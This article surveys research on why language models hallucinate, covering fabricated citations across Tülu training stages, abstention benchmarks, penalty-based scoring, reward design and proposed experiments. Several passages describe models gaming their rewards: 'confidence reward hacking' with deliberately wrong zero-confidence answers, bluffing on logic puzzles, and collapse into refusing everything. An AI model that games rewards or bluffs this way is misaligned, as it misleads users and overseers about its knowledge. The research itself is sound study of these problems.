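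The study does show that a careless reward would favour the wrong model. Naboulsi trained a simple scorer on surface features of the citations, such as their number and whether the format looked right. It rated the finished OLMo 2 model's answer higher than the base model's in 86 per cent of pairs, but showed almost no preference when both answers contained the same number of citations. So rewarding models for including sources could increase fabrication simply by leading them to cite more.

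The internal state of one tuned model, Tülu 3 8B, also carried information about which of its citations were fake. A probe on that state separated real from invented citations with an AUROC of 0.89 on questions it had not been trained on. A probe for question difficulty reached only 0.52, so difficulty doesn't explain the result. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations, so the signal is specific to the task, like several that other researchers have found.

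### How far to trust the citation counts

The study used an automated pipeline to decide which citations were real. The pipeline first checked them against databases such as Crossref and PubMed, but the results matched a person's labels on only 46 per cent of a sample of 50. A real paper that is missing from the databases fails this check, just as an invented one does. A language model with web search then reviewed the citations that had failed, which raised agreement to 96 per cent. But 88 per cent of the sample was real, so accepting every citation would have been nearly as accurate.

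On a harder sample of 150 citations, the pipeline's estimated accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for accepting every citation as real. It detected 78 per cent of the invented citations, but about a fifth of those it flagged as invented were real. These false flags inflate the tuned models' rates most, because those models produce most of the citations, but they are too few to explain a rise from 5 to 57 per cent.

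The judge's standards also shifted during the run. It classified 37 per cent of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and about half of the rest, although the mix of material had hardly changed. Naboulsi found no sign that the shift affected some training stages more than others.

The databases had wrongly confirmed some citations, so the judge re-examined 6,852 of their confirmations, and the main figures include the resulting correction. Without it, the finished models' rate on obscure questions is 50 per cent instead of 57, and the tuned models' rate when asked for citations is 57 per cent instead of 74.

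One person, Naboulsi, supplied all the human labels. The judge also had no access to the main database of US court decisions, so the legal results are less certain than the others. The direction of the differences is more reliable than the exact percentages. The results don't apply directly to closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude, which the study didn't test.

### The same models on unanswerable questions

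A different test of the same Tülu checkpoints suggests the opposite. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but the dog's weight isn't given. Other questions are about the future, contain a false assumption or depend on personal opinion. A model passes if it declines to answer, expresses real doubt, asks for the missing detail or corrects the false assumption.

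| Stage | 8B: gave a citation | 8B: abstained when it should | 70B: gave a citation | 70B: abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1) | 21% | 44% | 19% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 43% | 67% | 57% |
| After DPO | 80% | 53% | 84% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 51% | 84% | 66% |

The citation columns come from Naboulsi and the abstention columns from Kirichenko and colleagues. By the end of training, the models cited about four times as often and abstained more often when they should. In the 8-billion-parameter family, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 42 to 75 per cent. The rise in abstention is evidence against the idea that post-training simply teaches models to guess.

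The improvement may be slightly overstated, because Tülu's training data included examples from one of the 20 datasets and because a base model that wanders off the question may score low for reasons unrelated to guessing. The average also hides that abstention on questions with missing context, like the one about the dog, dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples contained too few such questions.

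We can learn little from these questions, or from the unanswerable ones that Nguyen and colleagues used, about how a model handles facts it failed to learn. A model could get better at recognizing impossible questions and still invent people's birthdays as often as before.

### Training models to reason

The average drop in abstention that Ravikumar cites for reasoning models comes from two comparisons by Kirichenko and colleagues. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B abstained on 46 per cent of the questions where it should have, compared with 66 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, the tuned model it came from. s1.1 32B abstained on 43 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the Qwen model it came from.

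Both reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning from a stronger model that had been rewarded for correct answers. Neither went through reinforcement learning in that step, so the result is weaker evidence about rewards than people often assume. In the Tülu models, where reinforcement learning was the last step, abstention fell by only one or two points.

The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working and then answered anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the working than in the final answers, and some models filled in the missing details themselves. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Giving s1.1 more room to reason made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention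 stayed level or fell. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 produced no clear trend.

The best direct evidence about reinforcement learning comes from Shi, Zhao and Song's *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Two were base models and two had already been through post-training. They rewarded only correct answers, so the models never got a reward for refusing to answer.

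After training, all four models refused to answer much less often, although every prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They refused at most 8 per cent of unanswerable maths problems and between 1 and 16 per cent of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

In one example, the original problem is to find a number erased from a blackboard. Someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 and erases one of them, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. Without the words "starting from 1", the problem has many possible solutions. Given that version, the trained model assumed that there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

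Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave models a point for refusing those. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate rose from 1 to 81 per cent on the unanswerable maths problems in one test, and from 1 to 94 per cent on the factual questions. Two other models improved almost as much or more, but the smallest hardly changed on maths. Accuracy on answerable maths problems usually fell by a few percentage points.

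The improvement on factual questions may be overstated, because the answerable test questions were all maths problems, so a model that had started to refuse factual questions in general would have scored just as well. The experiment is still strong evidence that the loss of abstention came from the choice of problems and rewards, since a fairly small change to both reversed most of it in three of the four models.

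### Which stage the evidence points to

The evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning makes models invent sources more often. In the citation study, the largest increase came at that stage, before any preference tuning or reinforcement learning. It also suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes models less willing to abstain on unanswerable problems, at least when every training problem has an answer and refusing never earns a point. The Tülu models show that this kind of training doesn't always do much harm.

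The evidence against preference tuning is weaker than the method's reputation suggests. DPO somewhat increased the number of citations that Tülu models invented, and it worsened calibration in Mistral 7B. But the same Tülu models abstained about ten points more often after DPO, and the 2023 calibration study found that most of the damage to calibration happened before preference tuning.

Tuned models give users more invented sources than base models, mainly because they supply sources far more often. There is no comparably good evidence that tuned models invent more when both answer the same number of factual questions. They usually make fewer mistakes on multiple-choice tests and questions about common misconceptions.

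## Whether models stop guessing when wrong answers are penalised

Shi and colleagues got models to refuse again by giving them a point for refusing unanswerable problems. But most questions people ask have an answer, and whether a model should attempt one depends on how likely the model is to be right. The usual way to score such questions is to deduct points for wrong answers. If chatbots guess because wrong answers aren't penalised, this deduction should make them guess less.

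### How a penalty sets a threshold

Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. If a model is 30 per cent sure of somebody's birthday, giving the date earns 0.3 points on average when there is no penalty for a wrong answer. The break-even penalty is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43 points. With a heavier penalty, the model scores better on average by abstaining.

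| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, the birthday guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, which is less than abstaining earns. Guessing and abstaining again have the same expected score at 75 per cent confidence.

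Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, common in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of an open rubric, which puts the penalty in the question itself, because no single penalty suits every question. Making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. A model that knows the penalty doesn't have to guess how cautious to be and can adjust, as students do in exams.

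Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could do well on a test that states one and still present guesses as fact in ordinary conversation. Such a test also has no separate score for a hedged answer like "I would guess 9 July", which is often the most useful reply.

### Four models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models the SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with the scoring rule stated. They ran both versions with and without their consistency check, which involves asking each question twice and abstaining if the answers disagree.

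The paper gives each model's accuracy and its average score when a wrong answer costs one point. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of wrong answers. These are the results when the questions didn't mention scoring:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
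| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed fewer wrong answers (19) and more right ones (10). Claude Opus 4.5 had already been declining about a third of the questions, and on another fifth it gave wrong answers that the check didn't catch.

Stating the rule also helped. The next table gives average scores with a penalty of one point for each wrong answer. A model that always abstained would score 0.

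| Model | No help | Rule stated | Check only | Rule stated and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Models guess more selectively when a sentence in the prompt says that wrong answers are penalised. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, adding that sentence helped about as much as the check, which requires generating a second answer and comparing it with the first.

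Kalai and colleagues also tested higher thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. They described the rule to the models as credit for abstaining, but a smaller trial that described it as a penalty gave similar results. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Without the check, however, all four scored below zero at both thresholds, so each would have done better by declining every question. A score below zero at the 75 per cent threshold means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

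Gemini 3 Pro could have scored higher by using information it was able to produce. It got 61 per cent right and 9 per cent wrong when it was given the check and no mention of scoring, which would score about 0.34 points per question under a penalty of 3. When it was told about the scoring but left to decide for itself whether to answer, it scored below zero. The experiment doesn't show why. The model's confidence in its shaky answers may have been above 75 per cent, as one would expect from the overconfidence of tuned models, or the instruction may have had too little effect on it.

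The experiment was mainly meant to find out which tests would reward a developer for adding the check, since the check lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary tests. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero slightly overstates the check's benefit. Abstaining can't improve a score when wrong answers carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check there with a procedure that picks the better of two answers, which raised scores by only a point or two.

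These tests changed the prompt without retraining the models. If years of accuracy scoring have taught a model to guess, one sentence in a prompt may not undo it, so the poor scores at high thresholds are weak evidence against the view that scoring causes guessing. Experiments that change the rewards during training are a better test.

### Training with credit for abstaining

In paired runs by Kang and colleagues, a higher reward for abstaining was enough to stop a model guessing. This is still the clearest experiment of its kind. Later studies that varied the reward have had less clear results.

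Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small tuned models on about 8,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, each with four options and an added "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The reward for abstaining, r, varied between runs. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's confidence is above (1 + r)/2, the threshold shown in the second column below.

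| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The results at the top and bottom of the table make sense. A blind guess among four options scores −0.5 on average, so when abstaining also costs half a point, a model never has a reason to abstain, and neither did. At 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, which avoided wrong answers but made it useless.

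Granite gave up little reward by collapsing into always abstaining. In the run where abstaining earned 0, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got 15 right for every 6 wrong. Had it kept answering those questions when abstaining earned 0.3, it would have averaged about 0.32 points per question, barely more than the guaranteed 0.30 from always abstaining. It therefore had little to gain from telling good answers from bad ones.

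Qwen did better, and Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. That conclusion is generous, because with a reward of 0.3, Qwen gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 than before training, but also 17 fewer right ones. Had it declined the same number of extra questions at random, it would have lost about 24 right answers and avoided 10 wrong ones, so its choice of which questions to decline was only somewhat better than chance. With a reward of 0, it gave as many wrong answers as before training and about ten fewer right ones. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be noise.

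On written maths problems without answer options, Granite abstained only 0.03 per cent of the time before training, even though the prompt told it to answer only if it was certain. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already tries and gets a reward for, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training, Granite got 66 per cent of the problems right, up from 46 per cent, got 34 per cent wrong, and never abstained.

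Jha and colleagues got around this by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which a random 30 per cent of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35 per cent of problems right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 39 per cent. Compared with the untrained model, the baseline they use, wrong answers halved and accuracy fell by about ten points. The result looks worse compared with the model that never learned to abstain, with 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 problems but 31 fewer right ones. Although the two runs used different rewards for abstaining, most of the improvement one would want in a maths model came from getting better at maths.

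Jha and colleagues also tried labelling as "I don't know" only the questions that the model had got wrong. The model did worse than with random labels, answering 21 per cent of the problems correctly and 34 per cent incorrectly, although Kang and colleagues had found that such labels work only when they match what a model doesn't know. Jha and colleagues suspect that there were too many labels, since about 60 per cent of the model's responses were abstentions by the end of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning couldn't correct this. When they raised the reward for abstaining to 0 in this version, the model declined 96 per cent of the problems.

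### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

A developer who sets a single reward for abstaining has to choose a threshold in advance, and Granite went from hardly ever abstaining to nearly always abstaining within a narrow range of rewards. The developer could instead have the model always give an answer along with its confidence, and let the user decide what to do with, for example, a birthday given with 30 per cent confidence. Such an answer doesn't count as a hallucination even if it is wrong.

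The reward then has to make honesty pay. In a scheme that Damani and colleagues proposed, a model that states confidence c earns

1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer, and −c² for a wrong one

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence c equals p. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns an average of 0.09 points if its stated confidence is 30 per cent and loses an average of 0.27 if it is 90 per cent. Because p² rises with p, the model also earns more by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

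Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to the penalty rule. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that averaging the penalty rule over many thresholds produces a reward under which it is optimal for a model to state its confidence honestly. Suppose the model sits the same quiz at every threshold from 0 to 1. Stating a confidence of 0.3 amounts to answering in every quiz with a threshold below 0.3 and abstaining in the rest. If the quiz with threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), the average score is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward.

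Small changes to the formula can make a deliberate wrong answer score better than a best guess. If the calibration part counts double, the reward for a stated confidence c becomes 1 − 2(1 − c)² for a right answer and −2c² for a wrong one. A model that has a 30 per cent chance of being right, and states that as its confidence, loses 0.12 points on average. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of zero, it loses nothing. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and it gives a higher average score whenever the model's chance of being right is below one half.

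The researchers trained small models under a range of rewards to see whether this happens. One set of questions came with passages, but the researchers removed two of the passages at random, so the model sometimes lacked the information it needed. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on that set.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
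| Damani and colleagues' reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| The same, with calibration counted double | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Calibration only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The original reward barely reduced accuracy. Tan and colleagues plotted confidence against results on a set of maths problems. The model trained with this reward was well calibrated, while the one rewarded only for correct answers was overconfident. The double-weighted version led the model to stop attempting some questions, mostly hard ones. By the end of training, models trained with rewards of this kind sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

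Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wanted. Under a one-point penalty, the best strategy is also to give up whenever the chance of success is below one half, and nobody would call that hacking. But on a set of difficult maths problems, the model trained with the double-weighted reward had an accuracy of nearly zero, while the one trained only for correct answers had solved about half of the easy ones. The first model had evidently stopped trying on problems it could have solved, as Granite had. The same reward did no visible damage on another set of maths problems, so the formula alone isn't enough to predict when a model will collapse.

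The model was wrong about as often with the honest reward as with the ordinary one, but its confidence figure better indicated when it was wrong. This helps users who see the figure and take it seriously.

### Does caution carry over to new subjects?

A developer can't train a model on every subject users will ask about. Jha et al. and Tan et al. mainly tested models on the kind of question the models had been trained on, so their studies leave open whether a model that learns caution on medical exams will also be cautious about local history.

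Shi and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a test. Refusals learned on maths problems carried over to factual questions, but perhaps only as a general reluctance to answer them, which would be of little use. A proper test would include questions in the new subject that the model can answer as well as questions that it can't.

Results from commercial models give some indirect help, because the broadest benchmark spans many subjects, and a few models do well on it.

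### What current hallucination rates measure

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore cancels out a right one, and a model raises its expected score by giving an answer that is more likely right than wrong.

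The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only in part or declined.

GPT-5's results on SimpleQA show how much the choice of denominator matters. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 49 correctly and 44 incorrectly, and declined 7. Its error rate could be reported as 44 per cent of all questions, 47 per cent of the answers it gave, or 86 per cent of the questions it didn't get right. With the check, the 86 per cent figure falls to 24 per cent.

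Artificial Analysis' rate measures how often a model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, when it lacks the right answer. It doesn't measure how often the model gives wrong answers overall. A model with 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions has a rate of 50 per cent. One with 20 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 60 abstentions has a rate of 25 per cent, although it gives twice as many wrong answers.

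| Model | Version of the benchmark | Right | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original, spring 2026 | 57% | About 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1, late 2026 | 79% | About 12% | About 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1, late 2026 | – | At most about 4% | 4% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 combine the model's accuracy, as published by Artificial Analysis, with its reported hallucination rate. Those for Claude Fable 5.2 follow from an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67. Gemini 4 Carbon's error rate can't be much above 4 per cent whatever its accuracy, because a model's error rate across all questions can't exceed its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly.

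Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score and the highest accuracy of any model on the current benchmark. It rarely misleads users because it answers so many questions correctly. But it still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, which Artificial Analysis counts as hallucination.

Under this definition, a model's hallucination rate can also rise because it answers more questions correctly, a problem the net score doesn't have. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question per 100 instead of abstaining, its wrong answers would stay at 12, but the number of questions it didn't get right would fall from 21 to 20. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise from 57 to 60 per cent. Artificial Analysis counts accuracy for 10 per cent of its overall Intelligence Index and the absence of hallucination, measured by this rate, for 5 per cent. With those weights,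 the extra correct answer would lower the model's index very slightly.

Still, a widely followed ranking now gives some credit for abstaining, which none of the simple right-or-wrong tests in Kalai and colleagues' survey did.

### Knowing more and abstaining more

Published figures sometimes show whether a model gives fewer wrong answers because it gets more questions right or because it declines to answer more often.

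On the original benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from Gemini 3 Pro almost entirely in how often it declined to answer. Accuracy went from 56 to 55 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points. With about 45 in every 100 questions not answered correctly, that is roughly 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Unlike the small models in the training experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost hardly any right answers.

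Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-5.5 differ mainly in their knowledge. GPT-5.5 declined or only partly answered about 6% of questions, and Claude Fable 5.2 about 9%. Nearly all of the difference in their rates of wrong answers comes from how many questions each answered correctly.

That comparison needs care because the questions changed in between, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across versions of the benchmark. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, corrected some and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so Claude Fable 5.2's lead in accuracy is probably not due to easier questions. Removing questions that nearly every model gets right should affect the hallucination rate less than the accuracy, because the rate excludes correct answers.

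At the other extreme, some very small models have very low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current benchmark, at 8 per cent. On an earlier version, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1 per cent. Models of that size can't store many specialist facts, so they must have declined nearly every question they couldn't answer, and perhaps many they could have answered correctly. A ranking by hallucination rate alone would put them ahead of nearly every leading model.

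### What the spread between models can show

In the spring results, guessing rates ran from 17 per cent for a version of Grok 4.20 to 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, and Gemini 4 Carbon has since recorded the lowest rate, 4 per cent. All of these models are tuned and write one token at a time, so the wide range shows that neither property fixes how often a model guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate covers 42 topics, so the model is unlikely to guess freely in any large domain. This is strong evidence that a capable autoregressive model can decline to answer when it should across a broad range of subjects.

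The spread is much weaker evidence about what caused it. Companies rarely publish the rewards they use in training, so nobody outside Google can tell whether Gemini's improvement came from penalising wrong answers, from different example answers or from something else. Models also differ in size, training data and how much they reason before answering. If changing the incentives works, we would expect low rates like these, but other changes to training could also have produced them.

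The rates also aren't evidence against the statistical explanation, which is about base models. Gemini 4 Carbon's base model may well have produced made-up birthdays as often as any other base model.

The benchmark tests short factual questions that models answer without tools, and a model that is careful there could still invent details when writing a long biography. The ranking also doesn't count the right answers a model withholds by declining to answer. A tester could measure this by telling the model to guess and counting how many of the declined questions it then gets right. Kalai and colleagues' data include this comparison for Claude Opus 4.5, whose accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent when the prompt said that wrong answers carried no penalty. It had been withholding about 9 right answers in every 100 questions. The number for Gemini 4 Carbon can't be worked out from the published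 rates.

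## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Comparisons between released models can't settle what makes a model guess, because the models differ in several ways. Tülu 3 and its base version differ in their example answers, rewards and usual format, and in Naboulsi's study they also differed in how often they cited anything. LLaDA and Llama differ in their training text as well as the order in which they write. To separate the explanations, an experiment has to change one of these things and keep the rest the same.

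Five experiments could separate the explanations. The table shows what three of the four predict. The fourth, that no model can avoid false answers, has no column because its theorems don't establish how often a model that is free to abstain will be wrong about ordinary facts.

| What changes | If writing in order is to blame | If the statistics of text are to blame | If tuning and scoring are to blame |
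|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Wrong answers stay common under every reward | The base model errs before any reward; later changes are possible | Accuracy scoring brings more wrong answers, penalties fewer |
| Order of writing | A diffusion model that can revise errs less | Both models err more as the singleton rate rises | No difference, since neither model is tuned |
| Abstentions in pretraining text | Abstentions appear, but on the wrong questions | The base model copies the pattern in its text | Later accuracy rewards remove the abstentions |
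| Training stage, in one format | Base and tuned models err alike | The base model errs wherever it lacks the fact | The tuned model abstains less on facts it lacks |
| Subject of abstention training | Abstention is poorly aimed in every subject | Abstention follows how familiar a subject is | Well-aimed caution carries over |

### One start, several rewards

In the first experiment, researchers fine-tune one base model on example answers that include some abstentions. Without the abstentions, a model may never learn to abstain, as happened with Jha and colleagues' maths model. The researchers then train three copies of the fine-tuned model on the same questions for the same number of steps. The first copy earns a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. The second also loses a point for a wrong answer. The third learns from a reward model trained on the choices of raters who can't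 look anything up.

The figures below are invented. They show three possible outcomes, per 100 test questions.

| Invented outcome | Accuracy reward: right / wrong / abstained | Error penalty: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Selective abstention | 42 / 57 / 1 | 36 / 14 / 50 |
| Random abstention | 42 / 57 / 1 | 21 / 29 / 50 |
| Hardly any abstention | 42 / 57 / 1 | 41 / 54 / 5 |

If the model trained with the penalty abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong, that would count against the view that writing token by token forces a model to make things up, because both copies write that way. If it abstained at random, that would count against the idea that models have a usable signal of what they don't know, since the penalty would have taught it to decline but not when. If it hardly ever abstained, that would count against the view that the scoring causes wrong answers,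 provided the model had abstained often enough at the start of training for the reward to reinforce it.

None of these outcomes would refute the statistical explanation, which the second and third experiments test instead.

For the copy trained on raters' choices, the comparison is with the fine-tuned model it started from. Suppose that model gets 45 per cent of questions wrong and the copy gets 55 per cent wrong (also invented). The usual formula for the number of questions each model must answer is

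n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Here n is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390. If both models answer the same questions, and exactly one of them is wrong on 30 in every 100, about 235 questions are enough.

But more questions can't make up for too few training runs. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 5 points (another invented figure), the researchers would need five or six runs with each reward to detect a 10-point difference.

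*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) found much larger variation with logic puzzles. The model could bluff by claiming without proof that a conclusion followed, which always earned a reward. Or it could honestly say that the conclusion didn't follow and list everything that did, which earned a larger reward, but only if a checker accepted the list. The rewards were set so that honesty initially earned 92 per cent as much as bluffing on average. Three runs that differed only in random seed ended with the model honest on 20 to 47 per cent of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. Researchers running the first experiment should therefore set the average rewards for honesty and bluffing well apart.

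Bottman and Oblomkov also replaced the checker with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start of training. Honesty then fell to 0.2 per cent or less. Two rewards with the same initial average can therefore produce different models, because only one of them increases as the model improves.

### Studies that have changed the reward

Several groups have already run the accuracy and penalty parts of this experiment. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained copies of a tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one set of questions and tested them on four. These are the averages when the models answered without looking anything up:

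| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Accuracy reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Error penalty | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |

The model trained with the penalty seems to have abstained selectively. It gave 31 right answers per 100 questions, while the model trained on accuracy would have kept about 19 if it had declined 48.5 per cent of the questions at random.

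The last row is not a good test of rater preference, because Wei and colleagues don't describe the preferences that the model learned from. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) isn't a good test either. It compares supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO, all starting from the same tuned Qwen model, and reports that the last two damaged calibration. But its DPO data pairs correct labels with random wrong ones or, for trivia and school maths, with an empty reply. A model trained on the empty replies learns that answering is better than not answering, which is little evidence of what human raters like. The part of the experiment with real raters still needs to be done.

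The effect of a penalty also appears outside trivia. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models on puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the models almost never abstained, but with one, they abstained on 5 to 15 per cent of easy puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of hard ones.

The effect of penalising overconfidence depends on the exact penalty. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights that initially abstained on 41.7 per cent of the hardest questions in one set. Rewarding only correct answers cut that to 0.3 per cent. One reward that also penalised overconfidence left abstention at 39.2 per cent, with accuracy about a point higher than under the correctness reward. Two other versions of the overconfidence penalty eliminated nearly all abstention. A researcher who tried only one of these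 penalties could easily draw the wrong conclusion about penalties in general.

The main confound is that a model can learn to abstain on every question. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *KARL* how this can happen. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always score above average and are reinforced. Such groups are common early in training, so the model may stop answering before it has found many correct answers. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model stops learning. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing led a model to refuse 99.9 per cent of the time.

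The grader can also cause a collapse. When Wei and colleagues used simple matching rules instead of a language model to mark the answers, their model got 3.6 per cent of questions wrong and essentially none right. This would have been their best result if they had measured only wrong answers.

### The same facts in a different writing order

In the second experiment, researchers invent a population and write biographies of its members. They train two models from scratch on the same text, one that writes left to right and a diffusion model that can revise its output. They repeat this with singleton rates of, say, 0, 20 and 50 per cent, keeping the size and basic design of the networks the same.

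If writing order causes the errors, the diffusion model should make fewer false statements than the next-token model at every singleton rate. If the statistics of text cause them, both models should make more false statements as the singleton rate rises, and by similar amounts.

The components for such an experiment already exist. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) kept the architecture and data pipeline fixed and changed only the order in which models learned to predict tokens. Miao and Kearns controlled the singleton rate by sampling people from a distribution in which a few appear very often and most appear rarely. Biographies like those Zucchet and colleagues used could supply the text.

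The main confound is that the two kinds of model learn at different speeds. Vicentino's left-to-right model was overfitting by training step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000. Stopping both at the same step would compare models at different stages of learning. It would be better to stop each one when it does best on text it hasn't seen, then check that both can recall facts that appeared often in the training data. The experiment should also vary how many steps the diffusion model takes to write an answer, since Guo and Tan found that extra steps made Dream's long answers more accurate but not LLaDA's.

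*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to controlling for training data. It compares how two models trained on the same data describe pictures. About 30 per cent of the objects mentioned by Dimple, a diffusion model, weren't in the picture, compared with 20 per cent for LLaVA-Next, an autoregressive model. But both scored 88 per cent on a test that only asked whether an object was there. This is some evidence against the idea that diffusion reduces hallucination, though inventing an object in a visible scene is a different mistake from inventing a fact such as someone's birthday.

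### Pretraining text with and without abstentions

The third experiment varies the pretraining text while keeping the model, the facts and the amount of training the same. One version contains no abstentions. Another includes exchanges in which somebody declines to answer a question about a person the text never describes. A third version contains just as many abstentions but places them at random, to check whether the model learns when to abstain or only how often.

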